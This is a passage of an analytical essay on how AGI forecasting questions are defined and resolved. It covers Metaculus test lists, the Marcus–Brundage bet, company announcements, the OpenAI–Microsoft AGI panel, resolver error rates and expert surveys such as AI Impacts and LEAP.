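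The flaws in the criteria also can't explain the change by themselves, because they were there from the start. The Loebner contest ran for the last time in 2019, in a format without judges, so it had ended before the weak question opened. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened in September, and administrators resolved it as ambiguous about a month later because the contest had ended. The weak question avoided this problem because it asks for a test "of the type" that would win a medal, and anyone can organise one. The SAT condition was in the text by 2023. Forecasters may have noticed these problems late, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

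The lack of anyone to run the tests is a more promising explanation. In *Is weakly general AI already possible*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, a contributor suggested that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when someone would find it worth doing. No company sells skill at Atari games, and a developer who wanted attention could announce AGI without running any test. A forecaster who gradually concluded that nobody would bother with the tests would move the date later, even while becoming more impressed with AI.

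Medians can also move later for a purely mathematical reason. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each month, so the median is about 34 months away. If a year passes without the event and the monthly chance is still 2%, the median is again about 34 months away. Its date has moved a year later, although the forecaster has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet.

The figures for the weak question allow a rough test of this. In June 2025 Metaculus forecasters put 25% of their probability before 20 November 2025, 50% before 7 February 2027 and 75% before 4 December 2029. If we interpolate linearly between the quartiles, a forecaster with those views would have put about 37% of her probability on dates before 23 June 2026. If she learned nothing by then except that no system had qualified, she would rule out those dates, and her new median would split the remaining 63% in half.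 This is the 69th percentile of her old forecast, around March 2029.

The actual median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028. Waiting alone would have moved the forecast even later, so any news during the year seems on balance to have moved it earlier. The calculation is crude, because some people never update their forecasts and the quartiles give little information about the dates between them. But it means we don't need a special explanation for why the weak question's forecast moved later between those two months.

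The median forecast on a smaller question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which sets a limit of 30 minutes, drifted in the same way. It was 28 February 2026 in August 2025 and 29 April 2026 by November, with only one more forecaster.

The passage of time explains less of the change in the strict question's median. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of resolution before October 2026 and a 50% chance before April 2030. If they had put 10% on the next eight months, ruling out those months would have moved the median to about late 2031. By late October, the median was June 2033. Forecasters must have changed their minds, or new ones with different views must have joined, since the number taking part rose from about 1,500 to 1,800.

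Some of the movement in the medians is noise. Between the middle and the end of October 2025, the weak question's median date moved two months later, while the strict question's moved four months earlier, from October 2033 to June 2033.

The reversal in 2026 is different, because waiting can't make a median earlier. Between June and late October, the weak question's median became nearly ten months earlier and the strict question's more than two years earlier. OpenAI released Astra in that interval, which is consistent with the shift, although other models and results came out too. In late October, the weak question's lower quartile on Metaculus was 23 September 2026, so forecasters had put more than a quarter of their probability on dates that had already passed. Some of those forecasts are probably out of date. Others may be deliberate, because the question resolves to the day a qualifying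 system became public, and the resolver could decide in 2027 that a system from September 2026 had qualified.

### How a list changes the odds

Both Metaculus questions require a system to pass every test on a list, so neither can resolve until AI systems have passed the last test. If AI systems first passed four tests in 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2031, the earliest possible resolution date would be 2031, however easy the first three were.

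If n tests are independent, and pᵢ is the chance that a system passes test i by the deadline, the chance of passing all of them is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a system has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, its chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. With ten tests, the chance is 11%. To have an even chance of passing all ten, it would need about a 93% chance on each. People who think a system will probably pass each test can easily overestimate its chance of passing them all.

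The median date for passing every test on a list also can't be earlier than the median for its slowest test. Metaculus has shown a median of 10 May 2029 for a separate question on a long Turing test with well-informed judges. The strict question includes a similar test, so a forecaster who accepts that date should not give the strict question an earlier median.

A threshold list requires only some of the tests. The chance of passing at least k of n independent tests, each with the same chance p, is

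Σ (n choose j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where "n choose j" is the number of ways to pick j tests from n. With ten tests at 80%, the chance of passing eight is 30%, of nine 27%, and of all ten 11%. The chance of at least eight is therefore 68%. Allowing two failures makes a "yes" about six times as likely.

Real tests are unlikely to be independent, since AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI develops quickly and a 30% chance that it develops slowly. Each test has a 95% chance of being passed in the first case and a 45% chance in the second. The overall chance for each test is still 80%, but the tests now tend to be passed or failed together. In the extreme case, a single cause determines every result, so a system passes either all the tests or none.

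| Rule | Independent tests | Partly linked | Completely linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass one named test | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pass all four of four | 41% | 58% | 80% |
| Pass all ten of ten | 11% | 42% | 80% |
| Pass at least eight of ten | 68% | 70% | 80% |

The forecast for a ten-test conjunctive list ranges from 11% to 80% depending on how closely the abilities are linked, while the forecast for the threshold list ranges only from 68% to 80%. Researchers disagree about whether one deep ability drives AI scores or whether companies simply pay for many abilities at once. Forecasters have to take a position on that dispute to give a sensible forecast for a conjunctive list, but they can mostly ignore it for a threshold list if they are fairly confident about the individual tests.

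### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The best-known threshold list comes from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, agreed on ten tasks and a standard of eight. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The tasks are, in shortened form:

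1. Watch a new film, follow its plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately without spoilers.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
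6. Write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines for a user who is not an expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries of Nobel standard, on the same terms.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the outcome would not depend on advances in hardware.

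At those stakes, an ordinary gambler in Brundage's position would need to be at least 91% confident of winning to break even. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, that would correspond to about a 60% chance of success on each.

The tasks vary widely in difficulty. Metaculus forecasters at the time gave a 99% chance that AI would read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance for converting proofs. Few people could do tasks 7, 8 or 9, and a reader commented under the announcement that these were closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Brundage needs AI to do at least eight of the ten tasks, so it must do at least one of those three and, if it does only one, all seven of the others.

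Suppose he is certain to pass the other seven and has a 20% chance of passing each of the three. If the three results are independent, he has a 49% chance of passing at least one. If he always passes or fails them together, the chance is only 20%. Positive correlation between tests therefore lowers the odds when a system needs to pass only one of several unlikely tests, but raises them when it must pass all of them.

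The discovery task no longer looks remote. OpenAI has disclosed its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. Judges would still have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery of Nobel standard, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Astra also turned the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check, which is the skill in task 10. Marcus and Brundage have since said that they would test this skill on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using only results in existing libraries of computer-readable mathematics. They would require success on all 20 papers, although the original list did not require success on every task. A system that converted each paper correctly 95% of the time, independently, would pass only 36% of the time.

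The bet also deals better than the weak Metaculus question with tests that nobody runs. Marcus and Brundage ask whether a task is feasible at a modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so that AI doesn't fail a task merely because no company saw a market for it. The drawback is that a panel of judges must sometimes rule on what a system could have done.

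The other is the extent to which a single system must do all the tasks. The bet rules out ten completely separate systems but allows some tailoring to each task, much as a novelist may study screenplays before writing one. Marcus used a tougher standard in a separate forecast, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. A company with one model for proofs and another for film could do poorly by that standard and still have a chance in the bet, depending on how separate the judges considered the two models.

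### Which rule suits a cluster

A list that requires passing every test makes each tested ability necessary, which is the feature of essentialism that Boyd gave up. This fits general intelligence badly, because people can have it and still fail some of the tests. The weak question describes its tests as easy for a typical college-educated person, but one of them requires a 75th-percentile SAT score, which by definition about three-quarters of students don't reach. A blind mathematician couldn't play Montezuma's Revenge from the screen, but nobody would doubt her general intelligence. There may be no human who could pass all four tests in the strict question.

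A threshold list allows for such gaps, so one neglected test can't delay resolution for years. If the weak question had required only three of its four tests, it might well have resolved in 2025, when GPT-4.5 did well in a Turing test. That assumes Metaculus would have accepted that test and overlooked the training-data condition. The question actually required all four tests and was still open in late October 2026, at least a year and a half after GPT-4.5's result.

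That early date would also have been a weak sign of generality. A model can learn from text to converse, interpret pronouns and do school mathematics, and only the Atari game required it to learn something new by acting. A threshold counts three closely related tests as three separate achievements. A system that forgot everything overnight could easily pass a list of ten tests if eight of them concerned written work.

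The remedy is to choose tests from different parts of the cluster, perhaps two each for reasoning, learning over several days, using a computer, understanding images and working with people, and to require a system to pass eight of the ten. A system could then lack any one of these abilities and still qualify. A question writer who thinks lasting memory is indispensable could require it separately, but would have to defend that choice against the case of Henry Molaison, who kept his intelligence after losing the ability to form new memories.

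The tests in both Metaculus questions take from a few minutes to 100 hours of play, and none resembles a project that lasts for months. A system might pass all of them and still be unable to replace an office worker. A system that could do every office job might also fail the tests because it lacked a steady robot hand.

Conjunctive lists are still useful for the stricter of two paired questions, because a system that passed every test on a broad and demanding list would be a clear case of general intelligence on almost anyone's definition. If that question did not resolve positively, readers could infer little, because one missing skill can prevent it from doing so.

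Whichever rule writers use, they should decide in advance what happens if a test lapses, as the Loebner Prize did. Suppose a system must pass at least eight of ten independent tests and has an 80% chance of passing each. The chance of a "yes" is 68%. If one test lapses, that chance falls to 44% if the resolver counts the test as a failure, but rises to 74% if the resolver drops it and requires seven of the remaining nine.

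## Resolving by judges, panels and announcements

People can often apply a concept they cannot define. Few parents could say exactly what makes a child too ill for school, but most usually decide correctly. Chen and colleagues rely on the same skill when they use clear cases to judge how much ability is enough for general intelligence. A question writer can rely on it too, by naming someone to decide instead of listing tests.

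A judge can also ignore a technicality. The weak Metaculus question excludes any system whose training data included ten or more SAT exams. If a company released a system that could do every office job, a sensible judge would call it AGI even if its training data included that many exams or nobody had run an Atari test on it. The drawback is that a judge with this freedom could also ignore good rules.

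Question writers have given this decision to AI companies, to themselves, to poll respondents and to appointed experts.

### Company announcements

The simplest rule is to wait for a company to say it has built AGI. The betting site Polymarket used this rule in a market for 2024. According to Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*, the market would pay out on "yes" if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announced by the end of the year that it had created AGI, and trading came to $907,000. OpenAI made no such announcement that year. Polymarket later opened a market on whether an announcement would come before 2027, and in early June 2026 traders put the chance at 12%.

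ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives the Polymarket rule a grade of C, for "multiple sources, no tie-break". Polymarket relies on official information from OpenAI and on a consensus of credible reporting, but has no rule for when they conflict. A system called the UMA Optimistic Oracle handles disputes. Someone proposes an answer, which stands unless another person challenges it. If someone does, holders of UMA's digital token can vote on the challenge.

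Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, has a more tightly worded rule, which Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces. The company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Descriptions such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" do not count. At least two of the listed business news outlets must cover the company's profile or finances, which excludes a firm registered just to make the announcement.

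The statements of September 2026 show how much this wording matters. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that, for him personally, "we're there". That probably fails Kalshi's rule, because he gave his own opinion and did not say that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Under Polymarket's wording, a trader could argue that Brockman is an official representative and that "there" meant AGI. Jensen Huang said "AGI has arrived" but did not name a company that had built it.

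An announcement rule is easy to apply because the resolver only has to read the news. Metaculus administrators could resolve *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* as "no" without assessing any model. But under such a rule, forecasters are predicting what companies will say. Solflare has listed a price of 71% for an announcement by any company before 2030, and its *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* has listed 44% for OpenAI by the same deadline. The prices may come from different days, but some gap is natural because other companies could also claim AGI in their marketing.

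Companies also choose when to announce AGI. One that is raising money may announce early, and one that expects AGI to attract regulators may never announce it. Kalshi verifies the outcome of its OpenAI market from OpenAI, so the company judges its own claim. For the any-company market, Kalshi bars anyone with material non-public information from trading. That stops an employee from profiting from a draft press release, but it doesn't affect what the company announces.

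### The question writer's own opinion

On Manifold, the person who opens a market usually resolves it. The creator of one market on the year of AGI takes the opposite approach to company claims from Polymarket, writing that "we'll err on the side of disbelieving" them. He aims to follow the spirit of the term. He would not count an AI that passed a test but lost coherence within a couple of hours, or one that was both slower and more expensive to run than a human worker. His standard is whether a company could replace a remote employee with the software.

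Another writer, who asked whether "weak AGI" would exist by the end of 2025, required that industry experts agree. Asked to explain, he said on Manifold that he would resolve "yes" only if he believed a system qualified and a majority of industry experts concurred. He basically expected AI to be weak AGI by then, but was betting "no" because he doubted that the experts would recognise it. One trader compared relying on experts to "asking the car salesmen how good the car is" and refused to bet, on the grounds that experts who sell AI are biased.

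Rules of this type work better when the title makes clear whose opinion counts. Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* resolved in November 2025, after its writer got a single AI to do more than five of the tasks on his list. He had offered to publish the conversations he used as evidence and had promised to keep his stake in the market below 50 units of play money. The words "I care about" in the title made it clear that the result did not mean AGI had arrived by everyone's definition.

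A judge can also disappear. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* opened more than twenty sister markets, one for nearly every year up to 2048, and then deleted their account. Under the description, a system had to be able to perform any intellectual task a human can and to "learn quickly, and learn from experience". Traders agreed that no system had met this standard yet, but disagreed about what would meet it. One suggested that a model that keeps extensive notes might qualify, while others wanted something closer to human memory.

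The user leading the discussion proposed resolving the markets by a long, adversarial Turing test. Some traders objected that this would drop the learning requirement. Another predicted that examiners would fill any such test with trick questions that catch current models and some people but would be useless within two years. Annulling the markets was also unpopular, because it would have taken back profits that traders had already made. One trader asked for moderators without bets in the markets, since people were already trading on guesses about the substitute rule.

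In November 2025 a moderator linked the orphaned markets to Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, whose writer looks for something like a remote employee. If that market resolves "no" for a given year and every earlier one, the orphaned markets do too. If it resolves "yes", the moderator wrote on Manifold, "we dig into the nitty gritty". That market's writer bets in it himself. He has promised to publish his reasoning and hear objections, which helps, but traders in twenty other markets now depend on him without having chosen him.

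Someone who bets in a market can avoid judging it by letting an outsider decide how it resolves. In the Manifold market *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common*, one trader did this for a list of predictions in Forbes. He resolves the predictions however the columnist later decides, even if he disagrees, and says this is why he feels free to bet.

### Polls

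A poll takes the decision away from any one person. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI* was to ask users each January whether AGI had existed in the year just ended, and to resolve to the first year that got more than 50%. Its creator explains, in full on a copy of the page, that nobody knows which definition people will settle on, so he leaves it "to whatever future people think" the term means.

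That is a sensible way to forecast how people will use the word "AGI", but it's less useful to someone who wants to know about machines, because the answer can change when the word's meaning does. A rule that stops at the first majority is also biased towards an early "yes". Suppose 48% of users believe that AGI exists, and a yearly poll asks 100 of them at random. Each poll has about a 31% chance of showing a majority. Even if opinion doesn't change, the chance that at least one of the first three polls does so is about 67%.

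The phrasing of a poll matters too. Another Manifold writer wanted to use a poll to check a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would soon be as smart as a "generally educated human". A trader asked whether the poll would include the context. Amodei had been talking about how a model would seem to someone who spoke to it for an hour or so, which is a lower standard than most people would assume from the words alone. A poll also needs someone to run it. On the yearly market, the writer was on hiatus, and a trader asked whether it was time for the 2024 poll.

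### The panel in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

An appointed panel can be small enough to study the evidence, and its members, unlike a question writer, don't need to have bets of their own. The red wolf panel worked this way and published its criteria. The best-known plan for an AGI panel was a contract clause on which billions of dollars depended.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to OpenAI's technology that would end when OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a note in The Verge, the 36-page contract defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter.

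That left the companies with a trigger nobody could easily check. A 2023 agreement added a financial test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. At the time, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

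The reported test was about the ability to generate profits, so someone would have had to estimate what a system could earn. That makes the profit figure less precise than it looks next to the charter's "most economically valuable work". Profits also don't measure how general a system is. A narrow program that designed one very successful drug might pass, and competition might force OpenAI to sell a general system too cheaply for it to pass.

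In 2024 Musk asked a court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", which would have put the model outside Microsoft's licence. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* said it was unclear how a court or jury could determine whether any model met the threshold.

According to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI had an obvious incentive to declare AGI as early as possible and regain control of its technology, and Microsoft had an equally obvious incentive to slow that down. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking" (Landymore, *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*).

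The companies' answer, in October 2025, was a panel. Microsoft (2025) announced that once OpenAI declared AGI, "an independent expert panel" would verify the declaration. Several things depended on the verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
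- Microsoft's rights to models and products, by contrast, would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

The panel removed OpenAI's power to end the payments just by announcing AGI. But the panel would meet only after a declaration. If OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to say so, the experts would have had nothing to verify, and a forecasting question that resolved on their verdict would have stayed at "no". Microsoft also did not announce who would choose the experts, how many there would be or what evidence they would need.

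In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but on 27 April they dropped both. Under the new terms, Microsoft said, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Field reports in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that the panel is gone and that OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI. The panel had existed on paper for six months and never received a declaration to judge.

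OpenAI and Microsoft had expensive lawyers and a great deal of money at stake, and they tried a verbal definition, a profit test and a panel before choosing a calendar date. This suggests that AGI is hard to judge, but it doesn't prove that AGI can't be judged, because the companies had other motives. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers, and Microsoft wanted predictable income.

### What an unreliable judge costs forecasters

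A judge who sometimes gets the answer wrong changes what forecasters should say, even when they are certain about the event. Suppose a forecaster knows that an event will happen, and the resolver errs 10% of the time. If she says 100%, her expected Brier score is

0.9 × (1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (1 − 0)² = 0.10

If she says 90%, it is

0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

No other forecast has a better expected score, and at 80% the expected score is back to 0.10. So her best forecast for an event that is certain to happen is 90%, and she can't expect the perfect score of 0 that she would get with a reliable resolver.

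More generally, if the event has probability t and the resolver errs with probability e, the chance of a "yes" is

q = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely should say 66% if e is 10%. Her best expected score is q(1 − q).

Resolver errors also make good forecasters harder to tell from mediocre ones. On events that all happen, someone who always says 95% has an average score of 0.0025, and someone who always says 80% has 0.04. With a 10% error rate, their expected scores become 0.0925 and 0.10. The gap shrinks by four-fifths, so a platform would need far more questions to establish who is better.

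A judge deciding whether a system is AGI is unlikely to err equally in both directions. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance that a system will qualify as AGI by 2030. She expects a cautious judge to say "yes" 70% of the time if one does and 10% of the time if none does. She should forecast a 46% chance of a "yes" (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1). A reader who sees only the 46% can't tell how much of her doubt is about AI and how much is about the judge.

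Standards can drift as well. A judge who has grown used to machines that write essays may no longer find essays impressive. If his threshold rises half as fast as AI improves, he will take twice as long to say "yes" as a judge whose threshold stays fixed. Question writers sometimes reserve the right to change the standard themselves. More than a thousand people have traded on Manifold's *AGI When?*, which supplies the date for a large countdown clock on that site. A note on the question says its Turing-test criteria are "still in draft form" and may change to fit the spirit of the question better.

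### How often resolvers are right

Few people have measured how accurate resolvers are. The best evidence comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company FutureSearch. FutureSearch's AI agents wrote 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 about subjects such as court cases, hurricanes and economic policy, and other agents resolved them in January 2026.

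Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each answer, and if they disagreed, a fourth running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 broke the tie. The three disagreed on 131 questions, about 9%. Two of them had identical instructions and disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on about 100. Rewording a judge's instructions therefore produced more disagreement than running the same judge twice.

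An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average, and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with roughly 8% at Metaculus.

If a resolver gave the wrong answer 5% of the time, even a forecaster who knew every outcome could expect a Brier score of about 0.05. The best AI forecaster in the study scored 0.134, and Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.015. A 5% error rate is therefore large enough to matter when comparing forecasters.

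These figures are probably much better than anyone could achieve on questions about AGI, because Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that their checking agents had rated "great" for lack of ambiguity and "very certainly" resolvable. "Will OpenAI build AGI by December?" would have had little chance of passing that filter. Even among the questions that passed, outside forecasters who looked at 149 rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

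Adding judges helps if their mistakes are independent. If five judges each err 10% of the time independently, their majority errs less than 1% of the time. But judges with similar backgrounds tend to make the same mistakes. The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any question, because they tended to trust search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source, and voting among them would not have corrected that. A panel of only AI developers, or only their critics, could fail in the same way. When a system is borderline, there is no correct answer, so a larger panel only measures more precisely what experts like its members think.

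### Answers by degree

When experts disagree, a question can resolve to the percentage who say yes. If ten panel members examine a system and six say it is AGI, the question resolves to 60%, and the platform scores forecasters on their distance from 0.6 instead of from 0 or 1. One Manifold writer has a similar rule. If he can't decide whether a system is AGI, he may resolve to an average of the probabilities that a few AI safety researchers give him.

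Forecasters still do best by being honest. Let s be the share of the panel that will say "yes", p the forecast, and m the share that the forecaster expects on average. Her expected Brier score is

E[(p − s)²] = (p − m)² + Var(s)

Var(s), the variance of s, measures how uncertain she is about the share. Her forecast p doesn't affect it, so she gets the lowest score by setting p = m, which makes the first term zero.

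Suppose she gives a 50% chance that three of the ten panel members will say "yes", a 30% chance that six will, and a 20% chance that nine will. The expected share is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 51%. Forecasting 51% gives an expected score of 0.055. Forecasting 30%, the most likely outcome, gives 0.099. A market can work the same way, with a contract that pays 60 cents on the dollar when 60% of the panel says "yes".

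Resolving to the share of panelists who vote yes suits borderline cases because one changed vote has little effect on scores. If a forecaster said 80% and an eleven-member panel decides by majority, her Brier score is 0.04 with six votes for AGI and 0.64 with five. If the question resolves to the share, her score is 0.065 with six votes and 0.119 with five. The platform also has less reason to annul the question, because it can still resolve when the experts are evenly divided.

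A panel that reports a percentage also fits Boyd's account of borderline cases, because it need not classify them as yes or no. If it met every January, it could produce a series such as 10%, 25%, 60% and 95%, which would describe a gradual arrival of general intelligence better than any single date.

The question writer has to decide whether panel members give yes-or-no votes or percentages. A result of 60% could mean six confident votes for and four against, or ten people who each think the system is 60% of the way there. A member who reports a percentage can also shift the average by exaggerating. If four people say 60% and a fifth moves from 60% to 100%, the average rises to 68%, but the median stays at 60%. Yes-or-no votes avoid this problem because members can't exaggerate how strongly they agree.

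Resolution by degree makes the choice of panel members matter more in some cases. If eight of ten members say "yes" and an organiser replaces one of the eight with a sceptic, a majority rule still gives the same answer, but the share of "yes" answers falls by ten points. A platform would need to name the members and their replacements early, and keep them out of the betting.

The most common objection is that people who use forecasts want a yes or a no. A regulator either grants a licence or refuses it, and a company either owes a payment or doesn't. An expected share of 50% doesn't tell them enough, because it could mean that the panel is certain to split evenly, or that it will be unanimous and is equally likely to go either way.

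Some of these decisions could be gradual. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft could have fallen in proportion to the share of the panel that recognised AGI, so that much less would have depended on a single vote. Where a decision is all or nothing, the platform can ask forecasters for the probability of each possible share of experts agreeing, instead of only the average share. A regulator who wants to act once two-thirds of the experts agree can then read off the probability of that, and another who would act at one-third can use the same forecast.

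## How much the definition changes the forecast

Two people can give different dates for AGI because they expect different things to happen, or because they mean different things by "AGI". The dates alone don't show which. The cleanest evidence on how much the definition matters comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly asked AI researchers about nearly the same event in different words. It assigns the wordings at random, so a large gap between the groups' answers must be due to the wording, not the respondents.

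### Every task or every occupation

Some researchers in these surveys forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast full automation of labor, which arrives when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 wording of both questions excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

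Every time researchers have been asked, they have forecast full automation of labor much later than machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to figures in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Yet the two events should nearly coincide, since jobs consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. If anything, full automation of labor should come first, because people also do tasks that belong to no job.

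| Survey | Researchers who replied | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

All the researchers surveyed had recently published at leading AI conferences or, for the 2023 survey, in a leading journal. In 2023, 1,714 of them answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the labor question. The response rate was 15%, compared with 21% for the first survey, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

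The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the second and third surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the date by 69 years, about five times as much.

Grace and her colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the labor question, respondents had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Considering specific jobs first may have made them more cautious about "all occupations". In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have forecast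 adoption despite the instruction not to.

Researchers in 2023 also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation of labor. This is weak support for the HLMI forecast, because each person judged only one field and the projection ignores any acceleration.

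### A year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied how it asked the question. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled opinion could answer both versions consistently. For example, a person who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "20" to the first and "50%" to the second.

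The two halves did not match. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median raw answers.

| Event | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 30% |
| Full automation of labor | 70 | 2% |

Respondents who gave probabilities for HLMI reached 50% only at 40 years. For full automation of labor, respondents who named years gave a 10% chance at 40 years, while those who gave probabilities were still at 10% at 50 years. Grace and her colleagues fitted curves to everyone's answers and found a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years on one form of the question and 34 on the other. They don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

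Forecasting platforms should worry that the format of a question could affect the forecast. If one site asks for the date of an event and another asks for the chance that it happens by 2035, their forecasts could disagree even if equally skilled forecasters had all read identical resolution criteria.

The published dates also depend on how the answers are averaged. Grace and her colleagues turn each person's answers into a probability curve over time, average the curves, and take the year in which the average reaches 50%. If one researcher is sure that full automation will come by 2080 and another is sure that it won't, the average for 2080 is 50%, which neither believes. Adamczewski found a similar split in the data, where one large group of researchers gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 and another gave probabilities near one.

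Adamczewski recommends pooling the task and occupation answers, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that readers pick one headline date anyway. Among 20 works citing the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. No respondent was asked the question that the pooled date answers, but AI Impacts already pools the two forms of its questions, and Adamczewski fairly points out that anyone who objects to his pooling should object to theirs. He also allows that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable".

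Calling these forecasts "unstable" is probably too strong. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that resurveyed 2016 participants and found that their HLMI forecasts had changed little. Researchers seem to give similar answers years apart when the wording stays the same, and different answers when it changes.

These surveys are now dated. The 2023 answers predate models that reason at length and agents that work for hours. Katja Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon". More recent forecasts come from other groups, each with its own definition of the event.

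### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who predicted accurately in earlier tournaments. They spend far longer on the questions than most survey respondents would. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

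The panel forecast AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. LEAP's definition, set out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
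2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

LEAP's cost condition is much easier to meet than HLMI's, which requires machines to be cheaper than people. If a system does the work at four times a person's cost, and the cost halves every year, it meets LEAP's condition today and HLMI's in a little over two years. LEAP's first condition is strict, because a system that beat top professionals in 999 occupations out of 1,000 would fail it.

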